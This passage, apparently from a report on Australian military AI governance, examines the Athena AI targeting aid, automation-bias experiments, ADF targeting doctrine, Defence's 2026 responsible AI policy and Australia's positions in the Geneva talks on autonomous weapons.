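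Gaetjens and colleagues use this to ask how commanders should weigh a machine's report against a soldier's, and what training they need to recognise automation bias. They do not consider whether the gas was lawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds Australia, prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare, so using it to clear a building that may contain enemy fighters would probably be illegal. In the scenario, the operator releases the gas through the Authority Pathway, the module meant to apply the law. Neither of the method's two law topics would have prompted anyone to check. The oversight is good evidence that someone can work carefully through all 20 topics and still miss a basic legal problem.

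A second scenario compares two operators doing the same training exercise. Operator A is tired from overtime, so the system takes over assigning vehicles and shortens its notifications. Operator A has already given several vehicles low-priority tasks, and the designers programmed the system never to reassign a vehicle that a person has tasked. When urgent tasks arrive, the system has to use less suitable vehicles, and its choices get worse as fewer vehicles remain. By the time Operator A notices, changing the assignments would disrupt missions already under way, and several of them fail. Operator B is alert, approves every assignment and has a much higher success rate.

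The system fails here partly because of a rule that protects human decisions. Each assignment is routine, and a designer could reasonably have let the software make any one of them. The harm comes from the whole series, which nobody approved. A list of decisions the software may make alone would not prevent this unless it also limited how many the software could make before a person checked the overall result.

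In a third scenario, a drone must briefly cross civilian airspace late at night to reach an urgent surveillance mission in time. Air traffic control doesn't object, but COMPACT blocks the route without an explanation. The operator can't reach anyone who could explain or override the block, so the drone takes a longer route and arrives after the mission has ended. Building a limit into software ensures that it applies even if an official forgets it, but also prevents sensible exceptions unless someone has the authority and means to make them.

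The other four scenarios are shorter:

- One country lends another a drone during a joint mission. The mission crosses a border, and the owner's rules of engagement do not allow the drone to follow.
- A cyberattack disables the system, leaving one operator to control 30 vehicles by hand, which would normally take about 120 people.
- Developers train the voice analysis mostly on white men who are native English speakers. It underrates how well other people cope with stress, and Defence turns them down as operators.
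- An eye tracker mistakes an operator's involuntary eye movements for inattention, and the operator misses a promotion.

### What the first trial found

Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence develop an accountability framework for decisions made by or with AI, review its training for operators and commanders, and adopt a policy on data. They called these policy gaps but acknowledged they had not had time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly. The recommendations are sensible, but the study can't show that the gaps existed.

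Some findings about AIM itself are more useful. For example, operators had no way to acknowledge a message, so the logs could not show whether an operator had seen a warning or had been too busy to respond. An accident investigator would need to know this before blaming the operator. Gaetjens and colleagues also questioned whether the operator would hold a high enough rank to make decisions that about 70 people used to make.

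They wanted two main additions to the method. The first was a tool for selecting the relevant topics, because few teams have time to study all 20. A team would rate each topic from 1, for little or no risk, to 3, for a risk it must address before deployment, and spend most of its time on the 3s. The second was a glossary, because the method uses some terms in unusual ways. Its "accountability" topic, for example, is mostly about keeping records, so it does not easily cover who should answer for a bad outcome, which was one of the study's main concerns. Gaetjens and colleagues also suggested a guidebook for each tool, a broader law facet, and new topics such as data and interfaces.

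The glossary would be easy to write and clearly helpful. The rating tool is riskier, because a team would have to judge which topics mattered before studying them. Gaetjens and colleagues expected their scenarios to identify the most relevant topics, but the scenarios raised problems that cut across topics, so they went back to considering all 20. A team that rated "law" as a 1 for a surveillance system might never discover that someone could use the system to release tear gas. It would be safer to review every topic briefly and use the ratings only to decide which ones to study in depth.

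Gaetjens and colleagues, including Kate Devitt, who had co-written the method, described it as "comprehensive and effective". They did not test the scenarios on operators. The study also did not change a design, because AIM was already built and was never intended for deployment. It shows that one person can use the topics to produce a list of plausible risks in about two months. Another careful person might have produced much the same list without the topics, especially with access to the operators' complaints from 2018.

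### How Athena AI works

The second trial involved a product that a company was actually building. Athena AI was designed to recognise people and objects that soldiers may not attack. Based on the description by Roberson and colleagues, it works roughly like this:

1. The software receives video of the battlefield.
2. A neural network finds people and objects in the picture and looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury.
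3. The software applies rules drawn from a legal and ethical framework and alerts the operator to anyone or anything that cannot be targeted.
4. It also displays information for judging a strike, such as the probability of blast damage and the network's confidence in its classifications.
5. The operator decides whether to attack.

Roberson and colleagues give the example of a vehicle driving through a city. The people and buildings that a strike would endanger change constantly as the vehicle moves, and the software is supposed to help the operator keep up, so its speed matters. In *Eyes at the Edge*, a 2025 interview in Inside Unmanned Systems, the software company's co-founder Stephen Bornstein said that the software once processed one frame a second and could now process five, at much higher resolution, on hardware of the same size. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about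 14 metres between frames at the old speed and less than 3 metres at the new one. This is a real improvement, but a faster network can still misclassify objects.

Roberson and colleagues describe Galliott and Scholz's "minimally-just" AI as one of the project's ethical foundations. The main difference is that Athena AI warns a person, whereas Galliott and Scholz's weapon would abort an attack by itself. Athena AI's value therefore depends on how operators respond to its warnings.

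### What the lawyers and ethicists changed

The project began in 2018. A former ADF legal officer wrote scenarios in which soldiers had to make difficult decisions with limited information, and academics, Defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. The engineers used the scenarios to plan the user interface and the rules in the software.

In workshops during 2019, philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts discussed how to express the law and rules of engagement in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts. The team also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions from the Open Data Institute, to consider problems such as biased or mislabelled data. It recorded the risks in an ethical risk matrix, which it revisited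 at every project milestone.

Roberson and colleagues report that the team added to the AI's training to reduce ethical risk, and that it can trace each network back to its training data, settings and test results, including its performance on video outside its training data. These records are probably the most valuable outcome, because a legal reviewer needs this evidence and often can't get it from a seller.

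Roberson and colleagues do not describe a feature that the engineers removed or redesigned because a lawyer or ethicist objected, so it is hard to tell how different the product would have been without the lawyers and ethicists. The project made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator, but testing was still under way, and the case study includes no measurements of it, such as how often the network missed a surrender or how often operators made better decisions with the software than without it.

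Another problem is that the workshops took place before Defence published the method in 2021. Roberson and colleagues explain that some of the project's techniques became tools in the published guide, so Athena AI is partly a source of the method. Tools developed on this project would be expected to suit it, and a fair test would need a project that had no part in creating them.

### From protecting people to finding targets

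Athena AI's uses have grown well beyond warning soldiers about protected people. The Warfighter, a prototype ground vehicle, carried an early version, according to Wong's *Cyborg Dynamics Warfighter UGV development breaks cover*, written for the defence publisher Janes. By 2023, the company was listing Army headquarters, the Army's combat engineers and DSTG's weapons division among its customers (Athena AI, 2023). Its data sheet promised faster links between sensors and weapons first, then better compliance with the law. Stoago's summary of tender data, *What does ATHENA ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE PTY LTD do for the Australian Government?*, counts 18 Defence contracts worth A$11.9 million since 2021, with more than half of that value in 2022.

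American companies bought the technology too. According to Defence Connect's *Red Cat announces thermal imaging success with Athena AI*, the drone maker Red Cat licensed it to recognise targets, identify weapons and tell friend from foe. Defence Connect's *Athena AI signs trio of purchase orders with US DOD suppliers* reports three more orders from companies that supply the Pentagon. In March 2025, SightLine Applications, an Oregon maker of video processing software, bought Athena AI. Business News Australia's *SightLine Applications in strategic US defence play by acquiring Brisbane’s Athena AI* reports that Bornstein became SightLine's chief product officer. Unmanned Systems Technology's *SightLine Acquires AI-Enabled Computer Vision Specialist* (2025) lists fire control and defence against drones among the technology's uses.

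The change of purpose matters because the same error can have different consequences. If the network mistakes a phone for a rifle, a tool that only warns about protected people gives no warning, and the operator relies on their own judgment, as they would without the software. A tool that identifies weapons would show the operator an unarmed person labelled as armed. The 70-page framework was written for the first kind of tool, and the second needs its own analysis and probably its own legal review. The company may have done this work, but it has not published any.

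It is also unclear whether any force has used Athena AI in combat. Inside Unmanned Systems calls the software "battle-tested", but its evidence is that Australian attack controllers, the soldiers who direct air strikes, used the software in targeting scenarios. These appear to have been exercises.

### Does it improve decisions?

Bornstein told Inside Unmanned Systems that DSTG had assessed the software in one such exercise, with civilians and protected people whose roles kept changing. He said attack controllers made "both faster and more lawful decisions" with it. The case study lacked this kind of evidence. But Bornstein gave no figures and was selling the product, and DSTG does not appear to have published the results. Athena AI's data sheet also mentions independent reviews by DSTG and Deakin University, but not their findings.

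The best public evidence comes from researchers at UNSW Canberra. In an earlier study, which Dobos (2023) describes in a poster, people acted out battlefield scenes in front of a camera on a disabled weapon, and an operator decided whether to press a disabled firing button. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes a more carefully controlled experiment. In it, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching or walking past friendly soldiers. The stranger might be carrying a rifle, a phone or a camera. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or wrong labels in a style that imitated Athena AI's. The trainee officers could shoot by clicking a mouse, and their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

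Correct labels did not noticeably improve the trainees' decisions, and wrong labels did not noticeably worsen them. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident in what they could see for themselves and gave the labels little weight. These results count against both the claim that the product would improve decisions and the fear that soldiers will always defer to a machine.

The experiment could still have missed a small effect. It produced 972 decisions. If the decisions were independent, a third came from each kind of clip, and 90 per cent were correct without labels, the margin of error on a comparison between two kinds would be about 4.6 percentage points. The experiment could then easily have missed an improvement from 90 to 93 per cent. In real operations, that improvement would mean 3 fewer wrong decisions in every 100, and some of those wrong decisions could kill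 people.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. It says the experiments used Athena AI, whereas the journal article describes labels that mimicked it. In either case, the researchers tested how people respond to labels, not how accurately Athena AI recognises a surrender.

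Bornstein's claim and the UNSW result could both be true. A trainee watching one stranger on a screen needs little help, but an attack controller following several vehicles and a changing crowd may need a lot. The software would probably be most useful when people can't see well or have too much to watch. But that is also when they would find it hardest to notice a wrong label, so the next experiment should use harder scenes and include plenty of errors.

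### How to test the method itself

Testing the 2021 method requires comparing teams that use it with teams that do not. Even excellent results for Athena AI would not show that the method works, because a good engineering team might have built an equally good product without it.

AIM would be convenient to test because its operators in 2018 recorded the problems they had with it. Researchers could give the technical documents to 32 review teams and withhold the operators' reports. Half the teams would use the 20 topics, and the rest would work in their usual way. Every team would need the same amount of time and equal access to a lawyer, because differences in legal help could otherwise explain the results. Judges who did not know which teams had used the method would count how many of the recorded problems each team had predicted. They would also count false alarms, since a team could predict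 almost every problem by listing hundreds of risks.

Suppose the operators had recorded 20 problems, and teams without the method predicted 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. An experiment with 16 teams in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 3 problems. Detecting an improvement of 1.5 would take about four times as many teams. If each team were one person working for eight weeks, as Gaetjens did, the smaller experiment would take about five person-years. Shorter reviews would greatly reduce that time.

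Because finding a problem on paper is easier than fixing it in a product, a second experiment could ask several teams to build the same simple decision aid, again with and without the method. Operators would then use the aids in realistic scenes, and some should work without one. The main measures would be attacks on protected people, lawful attacks wrongly called off, and the time each decision took. The US Air Force has already run a comparison of this kind for products, the DASH 2 exercise. According to the US Department of War, it confirmed that AI can speed up decisions while people remain at the centre of the process. Speed would be the easiest of these measures to improve, and an ethics method should have to show gains on the other two.

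## Commanders, operators and Defence's rules on AI

A soldier using a decision aid such as Athena AI still needs authority to fire, which comes from orders. The Australian Defence Force (ADF) developed its orders for weapons that people aim. Those orders need additions before the ADF can use a weapon that chooses its own target.

### What the orders have to add

In 2002, Australia described its orders to a Geneva expert group on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. According to the Australian Delegation's *International Humanitarian Law and Targeting* (2002), a legal officer first prepares a profile of the target area, including its towns, schools, hospitals and dams. Rules of engagement then set the conditions for using force. From these, the commander decides which targets have priority and which weapons suit them. Soldiers receive "orders for opening fire", which set out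 how they may use force in their particular task. They also act out scenarios before deploying.

The Australian Defence Force's *Targeting* (2009) states that rules of engagement are enforceable orders and must be at least as restrictive as the law. The government can make them stricter for political or diplomatic reasons. The Chief of the Defence Force may also issue a targeting directive, which can cover who approves targets, how to estimate harm to civilians, and which targets are restricted or forbidden.

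The hypothetical loitering munition would need something extra from each of these controls.

| Control | For a weapon that a person aims | What the munition also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's certificate | The operator can handle the weapon and knows the law | How reliably the operator cancels false matches, with how many munitions and which version of the software |
| Rules of engagement | When the force may attack, and whom | Which level of human control is allowed, and who may switch off an abort rule |
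| Targeting directive | Who may approve a target, and what is off limits | Who may approve a type of vehicle anywhere in an area, and how quickly changes to the no-strike list must reach the munition |
| Orders for opening fire | When a soldier may shoot | When an operator must cancel, including what to do when unsure |

The rules of engagement would need a separate rule on self-defence for uncrewed vehicles, stating whether they may fire back when attacked or only when people near them are in danger. Under the 2009 doctrine, a targeting directive never removes the right of self-defence set out in the rules of engagement. But an uncrewed vehicle has no life to protect, and the Australian Defence Force's 2020 concept lists programming machines not to preserve themselves as one way they could reduce harm to civilians.

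### Six steps towards an unknown target

The ADF's joint targeting process has six steps. (The six-step process that Sanders describes for applying the law to targeting is a separate procedure.) For the munition, the steps would look like this:

1. **Commander's guidance.** The commander sets out the objective. The guidance should also explain what would make the attack pointless, such as the transport aircraft turning back, so that headquarters knows when to cancel it.
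2. **Target development.** Analysts study possible targets and confirm that they are lawful. Here they must confirm that every launcher of this type in the valley is lawful to attack. A launcher that friendly troops have captured would look the same to the camera.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. They need the software's error rate as well as the size of the warhead.
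4. **Force apportionment.** Planners assign weapons and crews, and must keep to the limit of two munitions per operator.
5. **Execution.** The force carries out the attack. For a target of opportunity, which planners did not select in time, this means finding it, fixing its position, tracking it, deciding to attack, and attacking. The software would do nearly all of this.
6. **Assessment.** Staff compare the result with what the commander wanted, and recommend whether to attack again.

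Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that target selection is a multi-stage process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates, rather than a single choice. This helps Australia's case, because people do most of the narrowing before the munition takes off, when they rule out human targets, civilian machines and every place outside the valley. The legal question is whether they have narrowed the pool enough for the software to complete the selection.

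The ADF already accepts legal advice about targets that nobody has found yet, which is a partial precedent. When planners know about a target in advance, a legal officer assesses that particular target in writing. For some air operations against targets of opportunity, lawyers instead brief the aircrew beforehand and do not assess the targets that the crew actually attack. The precedent is only partial because aircrew can understand a briefing and apply it to something unexpected, while any rule a munition is to follow has to be in its software or in the limits on its search.

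The estimate of civilian harm is harder to adapt. The doctrine requires a formal estimate for every target, and planners normally know where the target is. The munition could attack anywhere in 12 square kilometres, so they would have to base the estimate on the place where an attack would harm civilians most, or exclude that place from the search. Excluding buildings would remove very little of the search area. If the valley has three farmhouses, excluding everything within 80 metres of each removes about 0.06 square kilometres, or half of 1 per cent. Planners can't do the same for tractors that arrive after the exclusions are set.

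They would also have to decide whether software errors count. In 2002 the Australian Delegation called it "probably undecided" whether a commander judging proportionality must consider the risk of malfunction or human error. This is a minor point for an artillery shell, but for the munition it determines whether the commander has to consider the excavator driver at all. The chance of a false match in the valley is just under 0.5 per cent, which any commander would accept in exchange for destroying a dangerous launcher. Over 1,000 similar searches, however, it would mean about five attacks on civilian machines if no operator cancelled them, and each commander would see only the risk from their own search. The targeting directive could solve this by requiring commanders to count the error rate and by setting a limit for the whole campaign.

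New information can change the legal position after launch. When Australia joined Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders and others responsible for attacks must decide on the basis of the information available to them at the relevant time. This protects a commander who could not have known about a tractor, but not someone who learns at 6:08 that the aircraft have turned back, can still reach the operator, and does nothing.

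### Certifying the operator and the software together

The reliability of an operator's certificate depends on the test used to award it. If the ADF wanted to be 95 per cent confident that an operator cancels at least 95 per cent of false matches in time, and allowed no failures in the test, the operator would have to cancel 59 in a row (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). The calculation is the same as for error-free test flights.

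The test also has to hide the false matches among correct ones, or the operator will learn to cancel everything. If 1 match in 10 is false, the test needs 590 matches. At two minutes each, they would take about 20 hours in a simulator. The test would also reject many good operators, since someone who cancels 99 per cent of false matches would fail about 45 per cent of the time. A longer test that allowed a few failures would be fairer. Even then, the simulator would show far more false matches than a real operation, and an operator who has seen no false matches for months may react more slowly.

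Mark McCallum proposed in 2019 that the ADF govern autonomous systems as it governs military aviation. He was writing in a personal capacity on The Forge, a Defence website for military education. Aviation has one set of standards for designing and maintaining aircraft, and another for training and testing aircrew. McCallum pointed out that a machine that learns falls under both. Defence would therefore need new authorities to approve the data used to train and test such systems, and perhaps a scheme to qualify each system and retest it regularly.

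Aviation is a good model because pilots already lose their currency if they do not fly. Similarly, retraining the munition's software would suspend the operator's certificate until they had practised with the new version. An operator who has learned that the old software confuses excavators with launchers may not notice that the new version confuses bulldozers with launchers.

### Do people question the machine?

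The law and the orders both assume that people will disagree with a machine when they should, but the evidence for this is limited. The trainee officers in the UNSW Canberra experiment mostly trusted what they saw over the labels, but they were watching one stranger in a short video. A commander approving a target from a list may see only the machine's recommendation and a summary of the intelligence.

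Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is the most prominent case of approving targets from a list. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises the dispute over it. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that personnel had approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not replace human analysis, and it called the reported figures baseless.

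The Cove argues that an army needs a set procedure whichever account is true, whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700 and whether 10 per cent were wrong or 1 per cent. That is true, but an army also has to know its error rate before it can tell whether its procedure is adequate. The higher figures would mean 3,700 people were wrongly listed and the lower figures 37, and a procedure that could cope with 37 mistakes might fail with 3,700.

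A parliamentary subcommittee examined military AI in 2024, and the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records the expert opinion it heard. RAND Australia, a research organisation, warned that automation bias can lead even trained and experienced people to trust a mature technology over their own judgment. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted an "informed" human in the loop, someone who examines the results and knows about this bias. In its 2020 concept, the ADF expected some parts of its workforce to trust these systems too little and others too much.

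Officers may also not want to use such weapons. McCallum doubted the common belief among senior leaders that people who grew up with digital technology will happily rely on it in battle. They may trust software to recommend a film, but not when they are personally liable for the result. RAND was concerned about moral injury, the lasting distress a soldier may suffer after serving beside a machine that attacks an illegitimate target. Both points are arguments, not survey results. Even a good survey would be weaker evidence than watching what officers do, because people who say they distrust a machine may still approve its recommendation when they are tired and short of time.

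The ADF could measure automation bias in its exercises. It would give officers target files containing planted errors, sometimes marked as the machine's recommendation and sometimes with the same evidence but no recommendation. The bias is the difference in how often officers approve the wrong targets. Suppose they approve 10 per cent of wrong targets without a recommendation and 25 per cent with one. If the decisions are independent, about 100 wrong targets with a recommendation and 100 without would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ten officers could do this in a few days, but testers would need more officers to be sure the result was typical.

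### Ninety seconds to decide

A scenario in The Cove illustrates the problem. At 2:47 am, an Australian commander receives a recommendation to strike one of seven targets. An ally built the AI model. An ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target. The model's confidence is 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

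If a confidence of 0.94 is accurate and applies independently to each of the seven targets, there is about a 35 per cent chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.94^7). The softmax example showed that such figures can be inaccurate, and the commander has no way to find out in 90 seconds whether this one is.

According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this commander. The article proposes five procedures that units could try:

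- The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff flag recommendations whose training data is suspect, for example because an ally supplied it or someone recently updated the model.
- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five scripted questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
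- Every strike based on an AI recommendation leaves a record for later review.

The second officer is probably the most useful addition, if that officer looks at different evidence. The script is sensible, but five questions in 30 seconds leaves 6 seconds for each question and its answer, and the last is what the officer would want to know with 10 more seconds. A legal officer could not find independent evidence in that time, so for most targets it would have to be gathered before the recommendation arrived. Where it was not, the commander should let the target go unless waiting would put lives at risk.

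### One accountable commander

Under the Australian Defence Force (ADF) doctrine *Command* (2024), command authority belongs to an individual, never a group, and exercising it "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Commanders are accountable for whatever happens under their command, including any attack, even if they did not know about it and were not at fault. The ADF added a discussion of accountability to the doctrine to correct a shortcoming identified by the inquiry into Australian conduct in Afghanistan.

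This reduces the danger that responsibility will be lost across the nine stages. It also seems harsh on the commander who sent the munition to the edge of a town because someone had left the terrain limit out of a summary, but the doctrine separates accountability from punishment. It attributes most errors to misunderstood expectations, or to a gap between what people expect and what a capability can do, and warns that punishing people for such errors makes things worse. The commander would have to take responsibility for the mistake and see that it was corrected, mainly by whoever wrote the summary.

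Criminal liability is much narrower. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a commander can be criminally responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they knew about it, or were reckless as to whether it was happening or about to happen, and failed to take reasonable steps. A munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A commander could still be prosecuted for their own decision to launch it, but the rules on supervising subordinates would do little to fill the gap Caldwell identified. Rain Liivoja told the parliamentary subcommittee that in such cases the state is responsible because it decided to use the system.

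### From a concept to a policy

Defence's written rules on autonomy have developed slowly. The Australian Defence Force (ADF) approved its concept for robotic and autonomous systems in November 2020, partly because existing doctrine contained too little about them. The concept separates command, which is deciding what a force is to accomplish, from control, which is deciding how. It reserves command for people but allows either people or machines to exercise control. The ADF expected eventually to have to acquire autonomous systems for many roles, including lethal ones, and expected that some would have to make decisions at machine speed.

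The line between command and control is sometimes less clear than this suggests. One of the concept's examples is a decision aid that recommends courses of action and issues the orders once staff have adjusted and approved one. People are still in command if staff have time to consider the alternatives, but if they approve whatever appears first, the machine is effectively deciding what the force will do.

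A concept guides planning but does not bind anyone as an order does. Computerworld once reported that Defence would add a chapter to its guiding doctrine by the end of the following year, setting out a "clear position" on the ethical use of AI in warfare. No such position was public in April 2024, when Sanders wrote that Australia had yet to set out its principles for military AI. Around the same time, a University of Queensland research group told the parliamentary subcommittee that Defence's policy had been "confused and convoluted", and asked who was responsible for it.

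Defence told the subcommittee that all its technologies, including autonomous weapons, were subject to a "system of controls" made up of layers of governance, policies and procedures. The subcommittee was satisfied, and concluded that existing humanitarian law could regulate these weapons and that states would remain responsible where no individual was. This was a marked change from 2015, when a Senate committee was not convinced that existing law should be the only constraint. The subcommittee did attach conditions, saying Defence would need ways to test and verify its systems, designs that reduce automation bias, and staff who understand the systems' limits.

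Sanders's observation no longer holds. In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence released its policy on responsible AI, which sets out five principles: individual accountability; consideration of the effects on people; explainability; reliability and security; and reduction of unintended bias and harm. The policy covers AI from research to decommissioning, including the most advanced general-purpose models. It applies to the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, has its own framework.

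Defence needed its own policy because the civilian one did not cover it. The first version of the government-wide rules, from September 2024, did not apply to AI in the defence portfolio or the national intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025, still has "some exceptions", and Defence is probably still one of them. The exemption is reasonable for weapons, but it left Defence without the first civilian policy's useful matrix for deciding which uses were high-risk, and Defence's own policy has no such scale.

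### Who chooses the level of human control?

The 2026 policy's most important omission is that it does not promise a person will be in or on the loop when a weapon kills. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had recommended this for lethal systems in its advice to the subcommittee. The Human Rights Commission had gone further, calling for a ban on lethal technology that could not work with an informed human in the loop. Defence instead requires an "appropriate" control model, which depends on the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations. Its examples range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines.

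Defence makes the Accountable Officer responsible for ensuring that the model is appropriate. Its examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who mostly work far from any battlefield. Under the 2020 concept, commanders determine the level of control for each mission. The two documents are consistent if the Accountable Officer decides which levels a weapon may ever use and the commander picks one of them. That division would fit the nested limits of the nine stages well, but Defence should state it explicitly. Otherwise, when a commander wants to switch off the rule that makes the munition abort after losing its video link, both officers could reasonably think the decision was theirs, or both could think it was the other's.

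Supervision under the policy is mostly internal. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can examine Defence, but none of the outside bodies the policy lists has to approve a weapon in advance. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre will develop ways to check that staff follow the policy. It is also supposed to accelerate Defence's use of AI, so it will sometimes have to slow down its own projects to ensure compliance.

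Some critics think the policy is too demanding. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* considers the risk-based approach the right foundation but questions how it will work for systems that learn in the field. Electronic warfare (EW) includes jamming, where software may have to adapt to an unfamiliar enemy signal. The policy requires the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs to be traceable, which is difficult when that relationship keeps changing. ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025), published before the policy, urged Defence to update its rules so it could exploit autonomous systems, because crewed platforms cost too much and Australia has a small workforce.

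This criticism is stronger for jammers than for explosive weapons. A jammer that chooses the wrong frequency usually loses a few seconds and can try again. Defence could let learning jammers adapt freely within a permitted band, with their actions recorded, but require a tested, fixed version of any software that picks targets for a warhead. The policy's "proportionate controls" would permit this distinction, although nobody has yet made it a rule.

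The Cove proposes a matrix for writing such rules. It combines five phases of targeting with three speeds (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for AI: supporting a decision, recommending a target, and recommending then executing an attack. Each of the 45 resulting boxes would have its own standard. Defence could start with the few that matter most. To cover the munition, it would need to fill in only three boxes, one for each speed, for engaging a target with a system that also executes the attack.

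### AUKUS and shared responsibility

Australia will increasingly use AI that it has not built alone. The second pillar of the AUKUS partnership covers advanced technologies including AI. In their introduction to the *Australian Army Journal*'s 2026 special issue, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic expect this cooperation to create problems because laws and assurance standards differ and responsibility must be divided between countries and organisations. One of the issue's 12 articles, by Natalia Jevglevskaja and Renato Wolf, is about governing joint innovation. Others cover procurement, technical integrity in decision aids and how to express a commander's intent digitally.

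The editors also argue that AI changes the "choice architecture" of military decisions, meaning which options people see, how the information appears and how long they have to decide. This is a useful way to think about AUKUS. If an American company designs the screen and sets the confidence level at which a target appears, it has already shaped an Australian commander's decision, and no Australian order records that contribution.

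Allies also have different standards for human control. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British policy refers to human involvement that suits the context. The Cove argues that Australia has not chosen between such standards in its published doctrine, so in practice its commanders follow whatever standard an ally has built into the tool they are using.

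The Australian Defence Force has long experience of similar problems with ordinary weapons. In 2009 it told commanders to expect coalition partners to differ in their legal obligations, their interpretation of shared obligations, and their policies. An ally might approve a target quickly at a low level, while Australia needs approval from its government. The doctrine's remedy is to identify these differences early, resolve them where possible, and plan around the rest. Lawyers from each country also share their directives where security permits.

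Talking early works less well when a difference is inside the software. Suppose an American firm supplies the munition's recognition software and retrains it to find more launchers, so that it accepts matches at 90 per cent instead of 95. The next day an Australian commander launches the munition, relying on test results for the old version. Australia is responsible for the attack, and under its policy an Australian official is accountable for it, but nobody on the Australian side knew about the change. A list of responsible people would not have prevented this, but an agreement might have if it required partners to announce every update, supply the new test results and let Australia keep the old version until it had checked the new one.

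Such an agreement would sometimes leave the ADF with older software than its allies, which could matter in a fast-moving war. For target recognition, a short delay is usually worth accepting, and Australia could keep the delay short by running each new version on its own stored test images.

### Armed systems now in testing

Little public information exists about how Defence controls the armed autonomous systems it is testing. According to *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas 2026), Defence's chief data officer and its AI strategist said in an August 2026 podcast that commanders keep the final say and that experimental systems operate on ranges with physical limiters.

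Physical limiters are among the better safeguards, because a software fault or a badly written summary can't remove them. A range also keeps civilians away, so it is a good place to find errors. But when a system leaves the range, it may lose both protections. The munition's testers might record no harm in 1,000 flights only because the range had no excavators to hit.

"The final say" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a commander confirms each target, as with the notional aircraft in the 2020 concept, or that a commander decides to launch and the machine does the rest. Either would satisfy the 2026 policy, given an appropriate control model.

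Defence could clarify much of this without helping an enemy. For uncrewed systems such as the Ghost Bat aircraft and the Ghost Shark submarine, it could state whether any armed version may attack without a person confirming the target, and how senior an officer must be to authorise such an attack. Knowing the officer's rank would give an enemy almost nothing to exploit. Defence should still keep secret what a weapon does when it loses its communications link.

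## Australia's record in the Geneva and United Nations talks

Australia presented the nine stages of its system of control to other governments in a March 2019 paper, seven years before Defence released its policy on responsible AI. Abroad, it has mostly kept to the paper's conclusion that existing law is adequate, while pressing states to continue the talks in Geneva.

### How delegates received the paper

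Digital Watch reports that, at the opening session, Australia described controls at all stages of "design, development, training and usage" and said these ensured accountability and responsibility. It mentions no direct reply to Australia. Many European delegations said only meaningful human control could satisfy humanitarian law, and one revived a proposal for a political declaration on human control and accountability.

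Russia came closest to supporting Australia. It argued that existing law already limited these weapons, and that a person decides whether and how to use them when planning an operation. Both countries concluded that states needed no new rules, although Australia had described nine sets of checks and Russia had cited only the person planning the operation.

The chair, Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, later summarised the year's discussions. In his summary, published by the Group of Governmental Experts (2019), he wrote that human responsibility for the use of force "can be exercised at various stages of a weapon system's life cycle", which is consistent with Australia's position. He also mentioned that a few delegations had outlined national procedures for controlling weapons at those stages. This fits Australia's paper, though he named no countries.

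The same summary contains the main objection to the paper. Some delegations said that human judgment had to come reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. A minister's decision ten years earlier would plainly fail that test, while a commander's order 11 minutes before the strike might pass. Delegations also disagreed about whether someone had to supervise a weapon while it operated, and some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow this. The delegations found no shared understanding of "human control", and a few doubted that the term was useful.

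### The eleven guiding principles

In November 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the Group. Four of them overlap with Australia's stages:

- People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system".
- Interaction between people and machines can take place at various stages of that life cycle, and should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful.
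- Forces should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- States should determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.

Australia can't take much credit for the eleven principles. The Group had agreed on ten of them in August 2018, including the one about the entire life cycle, seven months before Australia presented its paper. Only the principle on interaction between people and machines was new in 2019, and by then several states were making the same point. The Group had also spent part of 2018 discussing "touchpoints", the moments when people and machines interact, from political direction before development to assessment after use. Australia's nine stages are a more detailed national version of that sequence.

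The principles also leave open the central dispute, which is whether to require a fresh human judgment for each attack, as the advocacy group Article 36 wanted, or to accept early decisions as a substitute. Governments on both sides could therefore endorse the principles.

### Joint proposals with the United States

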